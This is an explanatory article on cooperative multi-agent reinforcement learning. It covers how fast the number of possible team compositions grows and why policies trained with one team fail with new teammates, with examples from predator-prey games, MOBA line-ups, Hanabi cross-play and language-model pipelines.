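# Why the number of possible teams grows so fast, and what this means for training cooperative AI agents

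## What is a team of learning agents, and what changes when its members change?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and adjusts its behavior based on the rewards it receives. In the cooperative version, all the agents receive the same reward, so they succeed or fail as a team. Applications include strategy games, warehouse robots, vehicle fleets and scheduling computing jobs.

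Most standard methods assume that the agents that train together will later work together. In practice, operators restructure robot teams, rescale warehouses and enlarge vehicle fleets as demand grows (Akman and Kucharski, 2026, *PC3D*). When a team's membership changes, the agents typically have to train again from scratch, even if the task is the same (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022, *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*). Retraining is tolerable for two or three teams, but not when thousands or millions of different teams might turn up. The number of possible teams grows very quickly with the size of the team and the variety of its members.

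### Four predators on a grid

For example, in a small game from Mahajan and colleagues' experiments, four predators hunt four prey on an 8×8 grid. Each predator has a strength and each prey has a health. At every time step, a predator takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or try to capture a prey in a neighbouring cell. A capture succeeds if the combined strength of the predators attempting it at that step is at least the prey's health. A successful capture gives the team a reward of +1, and a new prey appears at a random spot. After a failed attempt, the whole team receives a penalty of 0.008 in one version of the game and no penalty in another. The prey wander, and the game ends after 100 steps.

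A predator's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose among its six actions, given what it has observed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. In most current work, a neural network computes these probabilities, which are more or less arbitrary at the start. After the agent acts and receives a reward, a learning algorithm slightly adjusts the network so that actions followed by good results become more likely.

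"Good results" means a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards to the end of the game, with later rewards counting for a little less. Agents are trained to maximise this rather than just the next reward because walking towards a distant prey is the right thing to do even though it earns nothing for several steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a capture at step 10 and another at step 40 give a return of 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰, or about 1.57, compared with 2 without discounting.

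The four predators have a *shared reward*. When two of them catch a prey, all four get the +1, including one that was walking away in a far corner. That predator's learning algorithm receives no direct signal that the walk contributed nothing.

Each predator also has only *partial observation* of the grid. Two different situations can look identical to it, and it will then behave the same way in both, even if they call for different actions. Memory helps, and Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history of observations and actions. The most common training arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution. The learning algorithm may use information about everything that is going on during training, but afterwards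 each agent acts only on its own observations.

### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In words: a group of agents faces a world that is always in some state. All of them act at once. What they do together, along with the current state, fixes the probabilities of the next state. The team receives one reward, and every agent gets its own incomplete glimpse of what happened. In the notation of Mahajan and colleagues the model is a list of nine items:

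$$G = \langle S, U, P, R, Z, O, n, \rho, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $\rho$ the probability distribution of the starting state. $U$ is the set of actions open to each agent. Agent $i$ picks $u^i$, and the picks of all $n$ agents form the joint action $\mathbf{u} = (u^1, \dots, u^n)$. The function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$. $R(s)$ is the shared reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Agent $i$ never gets the state itself, only an observation from the set $Z$, with probabilities $O(s, i)$. A joint policy $\pi$ consists of one policy per agent, and its value is the return it achieves on average:

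$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\rho}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

(Strictly, this definition has a reward that depends on the state alone and lies between 0 and 1. The predator game, with its penalty for a failed capture, is slightly outside it.)

Even one Dec-POMDP with one fixed team is hard to solve. Amato gives a formula for the number of joint policies that a brute-force search would have to try. In a three-step game with four agents, each with six actions and two possible observations, an agent can meet seven different observation histories. Each agent therefore has 6⁷ = 279,936 deterministic policies, and the team has about 6 × 10²¹ joint policies. Finding the best joint policy over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. The same problem takes only polynomial time for a single agent that can see the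 full state. Practical methods don't use brute-force search, and most don't guarantee an optimal joint policy.

### Changing the members

In this example, the grid, the prey and the six actions stay the same, and only the predators change. Three of the prey have health 2 and one has health 3. In a team with strengths (2, 3, 2, 3), any predator can take a health-2 prey alone, and any two can take any prey. In a team with strengths (1, 2, 1, 2), the health-3 prey always requires at least two predators, so even the strongest must wait for a partner. A team with strengths (1, 1, 1, 3) has the same total strength as the second team, six, but its strongest predator never needs help, so waiting wastes its time. The three weak predators can take nothing alone, and all three are needed to take the health-3 prey without the strong one. Habits that work in one of these teams earn penalties or lose time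 in another.

*Team composition* means which agents make up the team, what capabilities they have, and how many there are. To represent it mathematically, Mahajan and colleagues give each agent a *capability vector* $c$, a list of $d$ numbers describing what it can do, such as its speed, its accuracy or how fast it recovers health. *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (Howell, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose entries are payload, speed and sensing radius, with a zero for any capability it lacks. Mahajan and colleagues also scale the vectors so that the entries are non-negative and sum to one, which they treat as losing no generality. A predator of strength 3 on a scale up to 4 could become (0.75, 0.25), where the second number is there to make the sum one.

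A capability vector describes what an agent can do, but not its habits. For example, two predators of strength 2 may have learned different conventions about who approaches from which side, and their vectors would not show the difference.

A team is then a tuple of vectors, $\mathcal{T} = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$, and each team gets its own version of the task, with its own reward function $R_{\mathcal{T}}$ and its own transition probabilities $P_{\mathcal{T}}$. Teams turn up according to some unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{M}$. Training uses a small number of teams drawn from $\mathcal{M}$, and the aim is a policy that does well across all of them, including those that never appeared in training:

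$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T} \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[ V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{T}} \right]$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the value of the policy with a particular team, defined as before but with that team's rewards and transition probabilities. The policy may act differently with different teams. The expectation averages this value over teams, weighting each by its probability, so a policy that fails badly with a rare team may still score high.

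Per-team training instead maximises $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{T}}$ for one team at a time, starting over for each new team. Akman and Kucharski call the ideal result a "policy generator", which maps every roster, their word for the set of agents active in an episode, to its best joint policy. They set this ideal aside as often impractical, because the amount of training needed to give each roster its own policy grows with the number of rosters.

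In principle, a single policy can reach the same value as separately trained specialists. If every agent knew its team's full composition, and the network had unlimited capacity and experience, the policy could reproduce all the specialists' behaviour and switch between them as the team required. The single policy is worth having because it might do nearly as well after training on a few teams. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the unseen teams differ from the seen ones. Howell and colleagues separate new sizes and new mixes of familiar robots, which they call combinatorial generalisation, from robots with capabilities that never occurred in training. If predators of strengths 1, 2 and 3 all appeared in training, a team of (1, 1, 1, 3) is a new mix, while a team of (1, 1, 1, 4) includes a predator whose strength did not appear in training.

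### Five difficulties

Mahajan and colleagues list five properties that make generalising over teams hard.

1. Capabilities may be continuous. The maximum torque of a robot's joint can take any value in a range, so no finite set of training teams covers every case.
2. Possible teams multiply. Even at a fixed team size, the number of ways to combine capabilities grows combinatorially.
3. Capabilities must be tied to their effects. A "3" in a predator's input means nothing until the network has learned what a strength of 3 does to a prey of health 5, and in whose company. The authors call this grounding, and expect it to get harder as the team grows.
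4. Team sizes vary from task to task.
5. Teammates' capabilities may be hidden, in which case an agent has to infer them from behaviour, possibly while that behaviour is itself changing.

Grounding is the least obvious item, partly because a capability may matter only in combination with someone else's. *Capability Composition in Heterogeneous Teams via Barrier-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Morales, Egerstedt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ground vehicle that cannot enter water and a vessel that cannot leave it. The vehicle can cross a river only aboard the vessel, so studying the vehicle by itself would not reveal that it can cross rivers. The paper's method needs no retraining when agents join or leave, but it relies on designers to write down in advance the physical conditions under which capabilities combine. A learning agent that starts with only a list of numbers has to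 discover those conditions.

The list includes varying team size, but the objective above does not cover it because the distribution $\mathcal{M}$ ranges over teams of exactly $n$ agents. Mahajan and colleagues treat the loss or arrival of a member separately, in their bounds. Akman and Kucharski instead let rosters vary in size, with a separate Dec-POMDP for each, but assume that all the agents are of one kind. Results about changes in team size therefore do not automatically carry over to changes in the kinds of agents, or vice versa.

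### Three kinds of growth

Researchers in this field often write that some quantity "explodes" or "scales badly" with the number of agents. They may mean any of three things:

- The number of *team compositions* grows: how many different teams someone could assemble from the available kinds of agent.
- The number of *joint actions* grows: how many combinations of moves one given team could make in a single step.
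- *Cross-agent noise* grows: the part of each agent's learning signal that comes from its teammates' random choices.

Changing one thing at a time in the predator game shows the difference between the number of possible teams, the number of joint actions and the noise. Adding a strength-4 predator to the pool from which teams of four are drawn makes more teams possible, but each team still has 6⁴ = 1,296 joint actions. Giving every predator a seventh action raises the number of joint actions to 2,401 without changing which teams are possible. Making the predators choose at random more often can increase the noise without changing either count. Adding a fifth predator to the team increases all three, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse.

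They also differ in how fast they grow and how avoidable they are. Joint actions grow exponentially. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that with ten choices per agent, $N$ agents have $10^N$ joint actions. This is the biggest problem when one central controller picks every agent's move. A predator with its own policy needs only six probabilities, however many teammates it has. Some learning guarantees also avoid exponential growth. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) compares two bounds on regret, which measures how much the agents lose while they are still learning. An earlier bound, by Zheng and Lin, grows with the product of all the agents' action counts, while the new one, for a somewhat different learning setting, grows only with the square of the largest single count. For eight predators with six actions each, that factor is 36 instead of about 1.7 million.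 These are upper bounds, so the larger figure does not prove that the older algorithm needs that much experience, but the smaller one does show that regret need not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Cross-agent noise grows much more slowly. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) showed that the variance that teammates' exploration adds to an agent's learning signal grows linearly with the number of agents. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) approximates the total variance as one portion from the agent's own exploration plus one from each of its $N-1$ teammates. To keep the error constant, each update needs more experience as $N$ grows. If all portions are equal, a team of eight needs about twice as much per update as a team of four.

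If each team is trained separately, the total amount of training is the number of compositions times the training each one needs. Noise in the learning signal increases the training every large team needs, so this linear growth multiplies with the exponential growth in the number of teams. Sharing one policy between teams can reduce the number of separate training runs, but it doesn't by itself reduce the noise in a large team's learning signal.

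## How many different teams are possible?

Suppose an operator wants a team of $n$ agents and can choose from $m$ types, with as many agents of each type as needed. Two teams count as different only if they have different numbers of at least one type. This treats agents of the same type as interchangeable, so a type must include everything about an agent that affects the task. For example, if predators of strengths 1, 2 and 3 hunt in teams of four, then $m = 3$ and $n = 4$.

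### Four ways to count

Positions matter when, for example, each one has its own neural network or starting corner. In that case, (1, 1, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 1, 1) are different teams. Any of the $m$ types can fill each of the $n$ positions, so there are $m^n$ teams. For the predators, that is 3⁴ = 81.

If only the number of each type matters, (1, 1, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 1, 1) are the same team: three weak predators and a strong one. Dividing 81 by the 4! = 24 orderings of four things doesn't give the right count, because some teams have fewer orderings than others. (1, 1, 1, 1) has one, (1, 1, 1, 3) has four and (1, 1, 2, 3) has twelve. A better way is to draw a star for each agent and a bar wherever one type ends and the next begins. The team (1, 1, 1, 3) becomes ★★★||★, with nothing between the bars because nobody has strength 2. Every team of four is a row of four stars and two bars, and every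 such row is a team. So the number of teams is the number of ways to choose which four of the six places hold stars, which is 15. In general there are $n$ stars and $m-1$ bars, and the count is

$$\binom{m+n-1}{n} = \frac{(m+n-1)!}{n!\,(m-1)!}$$

If no type can appear twice, a team is a choice of $n$ types out of $m$, so there are $\binom{m}{n}$ possible teams. This count applies to games in which each character can be on the field only once.

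Finally, team size may vary. We can count the unordered teams with between 1 and $n$ members by adding an imaginary type called "nobody" and filling $n$ places from the resulting $m+1$ types. When $n = 4$, for example, a team of three predators is counted as three predators and one "nobody". There are $\binom{m+n}{n}$ ways to fill the places, but one of them uses only "nobody", so the number of teams is $\binom{m+n}{n} - 1$. For up to four predators, this is 34.

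| Types | Team size | Positions matter | Only numbers matter | No type repeats | All sizes up to this one, unordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 15 | 0 | 34 |
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 66 | 0 | 285 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 2,002 | 252 | 3,002 |
| 10 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 92,378 | 1 | 184,755 |
| 10 | 20 | 10²⁰ | 10,015,005 | 0 | 30,045,014 |

With three types and teams of ten, there are 59,049 possible teams if order counts and 66 if it does not.

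### When positions matter

Positions matter in teams of language models, for example. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs in which one model plans how to answer a question and another solves it using search tools. Nine candidate models for two roles make 81 ordered pairs, or 45 if we ignore which model has which role. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the small model Ministral 3 8B planning for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 74.27% accuracy, while Opus in both roles reached 31.71%. Opus was the strongest model tested but the worst planner, because it often answered from memory and bypassed the solver's search tools.

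Even when each member's role is fixed, the order in which they act can matter. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave made-up credit applications to four copies of a language model, assigned the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each copy could see the judgments of those before it, and the last one decided. Across all 4! = 24 orders, the share of applications approved varied by at least 14 percentage points with a 70-billion-parameter model, and by more with a smaller one, so the same four members count as 24 different teams. When the four instead judged independently and a fifth model combined their votes, order had no effect, so they count as one team.

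### How fast the counts grow

If positions matter, the number of possible teams grows exponentially with team size, because each extra member multiplies it by $m$. If they don't, the growth rate depends on whether team size, $m$, or both increase.

If the number of types $m$ is fixed and the team size $n$ grows, the number of possible teams is a polynomial in $n$ of degree $m-1$. With three types it is $(n+1)(n+2)/2$, so a team of 100 has only 5,151 possible compositions, compared with about 5 × 10⁴⁷ if order matters. Polynomial growth can still be steep. With ten types, going from teams of 10 to teams of 20 multiplies the number of possible teams by 108, and for very large teams each doubling in size multiplies it by nearly 2⁹ = 512.

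If the team size is fixed and new types appear, the count is a polynomial in $m$ of degree $n$. It becomes exponential when both grow together. For $m = n$ the number of teams is approximately

$$\binom{2n-1}{n} \approx \frac{4^n}{2\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

so adding one type and one member multiplies it by nearly four. Five types in teams of five make 126 teams, ten in teams of ten make 92,378, and twenty in teams of twenty make about 69 billion. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, summarise this by calling the unordered count exponential in the smaller of the two numbers.

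For example, if a warehouse keeps buying the same three models of robot, and robots of the same model are interchangeable, the number of possible teams grows polynomially. If the warehouse adds a new model with every expansion, the growth is closer to exponential. The number of teams therefore does not always grow exponentially with team size.

### Capabilities on a scale

So far the types have been a short list. If capabilities can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many types unless someone chooses a resolution. If each agent has $d$ capabilities that vary independently, and each is rounded to one of $k$ levels, there are $k^d$ types and $(k^d)^n = k^{dn}$ ordered teams of $n$ agents. For four agents that vary in speed, accuracy and health, with ten levels for each capability, there are 10¹² ordered teams, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ unordered ones. Using twenty levels instead multiplies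 the ordered count by 2¹² = 4,096, even though the agents haven't changed.

(When Mahajan and colleagues scale capability vectors to sum to one, only $d-1$ of the entries can vary independently, so the exponent is smaller.)

Competitive Pokémon is an extreme case. One player commands all six creatures on a team, so they are not separately learning agents, but the possible teams are counted in the same way. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VGC-Bench* that there are about 10¹³⁹ possible teams. Choosing six species from about 750 gives only 2.4 × 10¹⁴ combinations, but each creature can then be configured in about 5 × 10²⁰ ways, including its moves, its held item and how it divides a budget of points among six statistics. The statistics alone multiply the number of teams by about 10⁵⁸.

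### The cost of training every line-up

The best-documented case of a growing pool of types comes from games such as *Dota 2* and *Honor of Kings*, in which two teams of five fight each other. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and no hero appears twice in a match. A line-up is the ten heroes in a match, split into two teams. There are $\binom{M}{10}$ ways to choose ten heroes from a pool of $M$ and $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways to divide them. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives 4,900,896 line-ups for 17 heroes, the pool to which OpenAI limited its *Dota 2* system, and 213,610,453,056 for 40. In *Which Heroes to Pick?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give about 5.37 × 10¹⁵ for the 102 heroes then in *Honor of Kings*. Angliss and colleagues calculate about 4.85 × 10¹⁶ for *Dota 2* with 126 heroes.

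The number of line-ups grows polynomially with the size of the hero pool, because the number of players is fixed. But the polynomial has degree ten, so going from 17 heroes to 40 multiplies the number of line-ups by 43,586.

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games* also provides figures for estimating the computing time needed to train for each line-up separately. The researchers trained some networks on a single fixed line-up, with the two sides playing each other, and their playing strength levelled off after about 72 hours. Each run used half of what the paper calls a resource unit, which is 160 GPUs and 17,500 CPUs. The last column below multiplies 72 hours by the number of line-ups.

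| Heroes in the pool | Possible teams of five | Line-ups (both teams) | Training time, one line-up after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6,188 | 4,900,896 | 40,000 years |
| 40 | 658,008 | 213,610,453,056 | 1.75 billion years |
| 102 | 83,291,670 | 5.37 × 10¹⁵ | 44 trillion years |

Nobody would do this, and the system in the paper learned to play all 40 heroes in 336 hours by training on a few fixed line-ups first and then on random ones. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that every line-up takes as long as the one in the paper's example, but no reasonable correction makes per-team training practical. The researchers' cluster could run six or seven full-size experiments at once, or about 14 of these half-size runs, and the training would still take more than 120 million years. Training each possible team once, without a separate run for every opposing team, would take 658,008 runs,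 or about 5,400 years if done one at a time. Even that is probably too low, because each team would have to learn to face many opponents.

Training a single network on randomly drawn teams avoids separate runs, but if the network has to meet every team, the number of episodes it needs grows with the number of teams. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication*, calculated the number of episodes for a game in which agents collect objects on a grid. A manager assigns each agent one of five work regions, so $N$ agents have $5^N$ possible assignments. The instructions vary here rather than the members, but the combinations multiply in the same way. To meet every assignment at least once with 99% probability, three agents need 1,174 episodes for 125 assignments, and eight agents need 6,826,419 episodes for 390,625 assignments.

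The number of episodes grows faster than the number of assignments because random draws repeat themselves, especially near the end, when only a few assignments are still missing. For $A$ equally likely assignments, the requirement is about $A(\ln A + 4.6)$ episodes. If the eight agents were interchangeable, there would be only 495 distinct assignments, and about 5,300 episodes would be enough if each came up equally often. (Meeting an assignment once is of course not the same as learning to handle it.)

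### The cost of testing every team

The same formulas apply when exhaustively testing whether a policy works for every team. Wellman and colleagues survey a method that estimates players' payoffs by simulating every combination of strategies. In their example, three bidders in a series of auctions each use one of three bidding rules. That makes 3³ = 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten need simulating, each 10,000 times. With five bidders, symmetry reduces the number of combinations from 243 to 21. Even with this reduction, exhaustive simulation is impractical when there are many players and many strategies.

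Adding an opposing team multiplies the number of combinations again. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed a payoff for every combination of actions by two teams of three language-model agents, where each agent had three possible actions. Tracking every agent separately takes a 27 × 27 table, while counting how many agents on each team choose each action takes a 10 × 10 one. Larger teams also make each test more expensive because every agent needs its own call to the model, so Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of their team games.

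In language-model pipelines, a model's value as a planner depends on what the solver does with its plan, as the Opus result shows. Testing each of $m$ models separately in each of $n$ roles and combining the winners would need only $m \times n$ tests, but it can fail for this reason. Xie, He and colleagues (2026) therefore test whole assignments in *Which Model for Which Role?*. If the roles have $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n$ candidates, there are $m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n$ possible assignments, up to 1,681 in their benchmarks. Their search method looks for the assignments with the best trade-offs between quality and cost. It finds a substantial fraction of them for about 10% of the cost of testing every assignment, and most of them for 30%.

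That is a large reduction, but if the fraction stayed at 10% for bigger pipelines, the work would still grow exponentially with the number of roles. With ten candidates per role, adding one role multiplies the number of teams by ten, which cancels out a tenfold reduction.

Testing a random sample of line-ups takes far fewer matches than testing them all, and for some purposes it is enough. Over five days in May 2020, the *Honor of Kings* system played 642,047 matches against top-ranked members of the public and won 97.7% of them, with a confidence interval less than a tenth of a percentage point wide. An average can be this precise without covering many line-ups. Even if no line-up had repeated, the matches would have covered only about one in 333,000 of the possible line-ups, and playing one match for each at the same pace would take around 4,550 years.

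A sample can easily miss a rare failure. If one line-up in a million led to certain defeat, there would be about a 53% chance that 642,047 matches with random line-ups included no such case. The difficulty of testing every line-up therefore matters mainly to someone who needs a guarantee about every team, and less to someone who wants to know how a policy does on average.

### Different teams, same behaviour

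These formulas count teams, but two different teams may require the same behaviour. In the predator game, the prey have health 2 or 3. Adding predators of strength 4 to the pool raises the number of unordered teams of four from 15 to 35. But a predator of strength 3 can already catch any prey alone, so a policy can treat strength 4 as strength 3 without performing any worse. The 35 teams therefore present only 15 different problems. The difference between strengths 3 and 4 would matter if the game included prey with health 4.

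More often the match is only approximate. Two Pokémon teams that differ by a few points in one creature's speed count as separate teams in the total of 10¹³⁹, but most of their battles probably call for the same moves. Mahajan and colleagues prove a version of this for tasks in which rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on capabilities: teams with similar capabilities and similar influence on the task have similar optimal values. The raw count can therefore greatly overstate the number of distinct problems a policy has to solve. The size of the overstatement depends on the task, not only on the numbers of types and members.

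## Why does a policy trained with one team do worse in another?

A policy can do worse with new teammates for at least four reasons. The new team may need a different division of labour, follow different conventions, or have too many or too few members for the network's input. The network may also receive capability values whose effects it never learned.

### The best division of labour changes

In the predator game, the team with strengths (2, 3, 2, 3) does best to spread out, because it can then make four captures in a single step. If the team with strengths (1, 1, 1, 3) spreads out, only the strong predator catches anything. This team could make two captures at once if the three weak predators went after the same prey while the strong one went after another. More training with the first team would only have reinforced the policy of spreading out.

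A single network can learn both habits if its inputs include the teammates' strengths, but training with one fixed team gives it little reason to use those inputs. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit of a small army in the video game *StarCraft II*. The original scenarios always have the same units and starting positions. The researchers trained policies that received only the agent's identity number and the time step, with no information about allies or enemies. In several scenarios, including one with two stalkers and three zealots on each side, these blind policies won as often as policies with full observations. The blind policies learned something useful in all but four of the 14 scenarios.

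A memorised sequence of moves works as long as every battle starts the same way, but it cannot adapt when a short-range fighter replaces a long-range one.

### Strangers follow different conventions

A team can also fail when the new member has the same capabilities as the old one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. The players score the lever's value if they both choose it, and nothing if they choose different levers.

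Agents that train together settle by chance on one of the nine 1-point levers and score 1 every time. Two agents from separate training runs pick the same lever about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9-point lever, the only one that strangers can single out without prior agreement, but ordinary training steers agents away from it because it is worth less.

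Researchers measure this problem by comparing *self-play*, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play*, in which they play with agents from other training runs. Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team tries to build five stacks of cards in order, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give each other hints about colour or rank, but hints are limited, so good teams develop conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning.

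In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, then a leading learning algorithm for Hanabi, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

The researchers' remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the colours separately for each agent during training, so a convention that depends on one particular colour stops working. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable. Self-play scores hardly changed.

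Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so playing well with those agents did not guarantee that it would play well with people.

### More strangers, more misunderstandings

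Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the failure still occurs with ordinary settings and gets much worse as the team grows. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi agents with IPPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations. They varied the entropy bonus, an extra reward agents get for spreading their choices over several actions.

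| Players | Weak bonus, self-play | Weak bonus, cross-play | Strong bonus, self-play | Strong bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the weak bonus, agents in teams of any size play almost perfectly with their training partners, but teams of four or five strangers score almost nothing. This is probably because each additional stranger may misread a hint, and a few wrongly played cards end the game. Team size still matters when agents are trained with Other-Play. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), three-player teams trained with Other-Play fell from 23.98 points in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play, a larger drop than with two players.

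A small game from Forkel and colleagues' paper shows why the strong bonus helps. Two players each choose A, B or C. They score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they score 1. Ordinary training settles on A or on B, and a large group of such agents averages 0 in cross-play. A strong entropy bonus keeps both players choosing somewhat randomly, so neither can rely on the other to choose A, and C has the highest expected score. After training, the researchers have each agent always take its most probable action, which is C in every run.

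With a strong enough bonus, an idealised version of the training process provably reaches the same policy from any starting point, though that policy may be a bad one. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

Cross-play between runs of the same program might also underestimate the problem, since agents from different developers would differ in more than their random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this for Other-Play in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule. Across 11 versions that played Yokai competently, agents averaged 4.85 points with partners from other versions and 4.89 with partners from their own, so cross-play between seeds was a good enough test for this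 one algorithm and game.

However, those agents were all trained by the same method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired Forkel and colleagues' strong-bonus agents with a Hanabi program that follows conventions popular among human players. The agents scored 24.43 with one another but 4.41 with the program, which scores 21.05 with itself. Training that made agents from separate runs compatible did little to make them compatible with a partner that wasn't trained the same way.

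The same paper reports much better results from language models that write policies as computer code. The models can test and revise their code only by having it play with itself. Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the human-style program, and 20.25 when the model first received a written description of the human conventions. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, conventional self-play agents scored 172 points with their own partners and 36 with strangers, while Fable's policies scored 200 and 196. So as of late 2026, strangers can coordinate well in some two-player games, especially if someone has written the conventions down. These results do not cover neural networks trained in the usual way, in which the failure is still easy to reproduce.

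The same problem occurs in larger teams with specialised roles. MARL-BattleGrounds is a combat game with teams of up to five, drawn from classes such as a healer and a tank. Its hunter can trap an enemy for four turns, but any damage breaks the trap, so teammates must avoid attacking that enemy. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026), in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, found that trained agents cooperated poorly with unfamiliar teammates and with an expert human player. The human also beat the winner of the benchmark's first tournament, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why the agents cooperated poorly with the human.

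Not every game produces this failure. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) studied a game with two distinct roles, an observer and a drone, and concluded that agents had learned more than their training partners' habits. Perhaps such a game offers fewer equally good conventions to choose between than the lever game, where the failure comes from having nine equally good choices.

### The network's input has the wrong size

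A standard neural network accepts a fixed number of inputs. Suppose a predator's network receives three numbers (two coordinates and a strength or health value) for the predator itself, each of its three teammates and each of the four prey. That makes 24 inputs. If the first layer has 64 units, each with one weight per input, it has 64 × 24 = 1,536 weights. A fifth predator would add three inputs, which need 192 weights that the network doesn't have, so the policy cannot run at all in the larger team.

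Losing a member is easier to handle, because the programmer can fill the empty inputs with zeros. But unless training included such cases, the network may respond as if a teammate with strength 0 were in the corner of the grid.

Takahagi and colleagues' earlier system for agents that follow a manager's instructions used inputs that depended on the number of agents, so they could not transfer its policies directly to teams of other sizes. Their 2026 version uses observations whose size does not depend on the team, which is one of several network designs that remove this obstacle.

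An input of the right size can still contain unfamiliar values. Schäfer (2022), in *Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated warehouse robots and tested them in warehouses with longer or shorter blocks of shelves. Robots that observed their absolute coordinates and trained in only one warehouse failed completely in the others, because coordinates outside the training range made their policies unstable. Replacing the coordinates with a picture of the immediate surroundings helped considerably. Schäfer varied the warehouses rather than the team, but an input such as the number of teammates could cause the same problem if it never exceeded three in training.

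### The network never learns what the capability numbers mean

Giving agents information about their teammates' capabilities does not guarantee that they learn to use it. Suppose a predator has strength 3 throughout training, and one unit in its network computes $w \times \text{strength} + b$ to decide whether to attack alone. If the right output is 6, then $w = 2, b = 0$ and $w = 0, b = 6$ fit the training data equally well. For a predator of strength 1, however, the first gives 2 and the second still gives 6. Only experience with different strengths can provide the grounding that Mahajan and colleagues call for.

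In 2022, researchers tested how well four common algorithms learn this, training each with and without information about teammates' capabilities. VDN and QMIX estimate how good each agent's actions are and combine the estimates into a value for the team. IPPO and MAPPO adjust each agent's action probabilities directly, and MAPPO also uses information about the whole team during training.

In the first predator experiment, the prey had health 2, 2, 2 and 3. The agents trained in two teams, with strengths (2, 3, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 1, 2), and then played without further training in teams with strengths (1, 1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 1, 3). Every strength in the new teams had appeared in training, but not in those combinations. Each result comes from eight training runs with different random seeds.

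Capability information improved performance in the new teams, most of all for QMIX and VDN. It also reduced the generalisation gap, measured as the difference in return between the training team (1, 2, 1, 2) and the new team (1, 1, 1, 3). Both teams have a total strength of six, so neither has an advantage in total strength. These gains are fairly impressive given how little the two training teams varied. Each member of one is one point stronger than its counterpart in the other, so a network could have done well in training just by recognising which team it was in.

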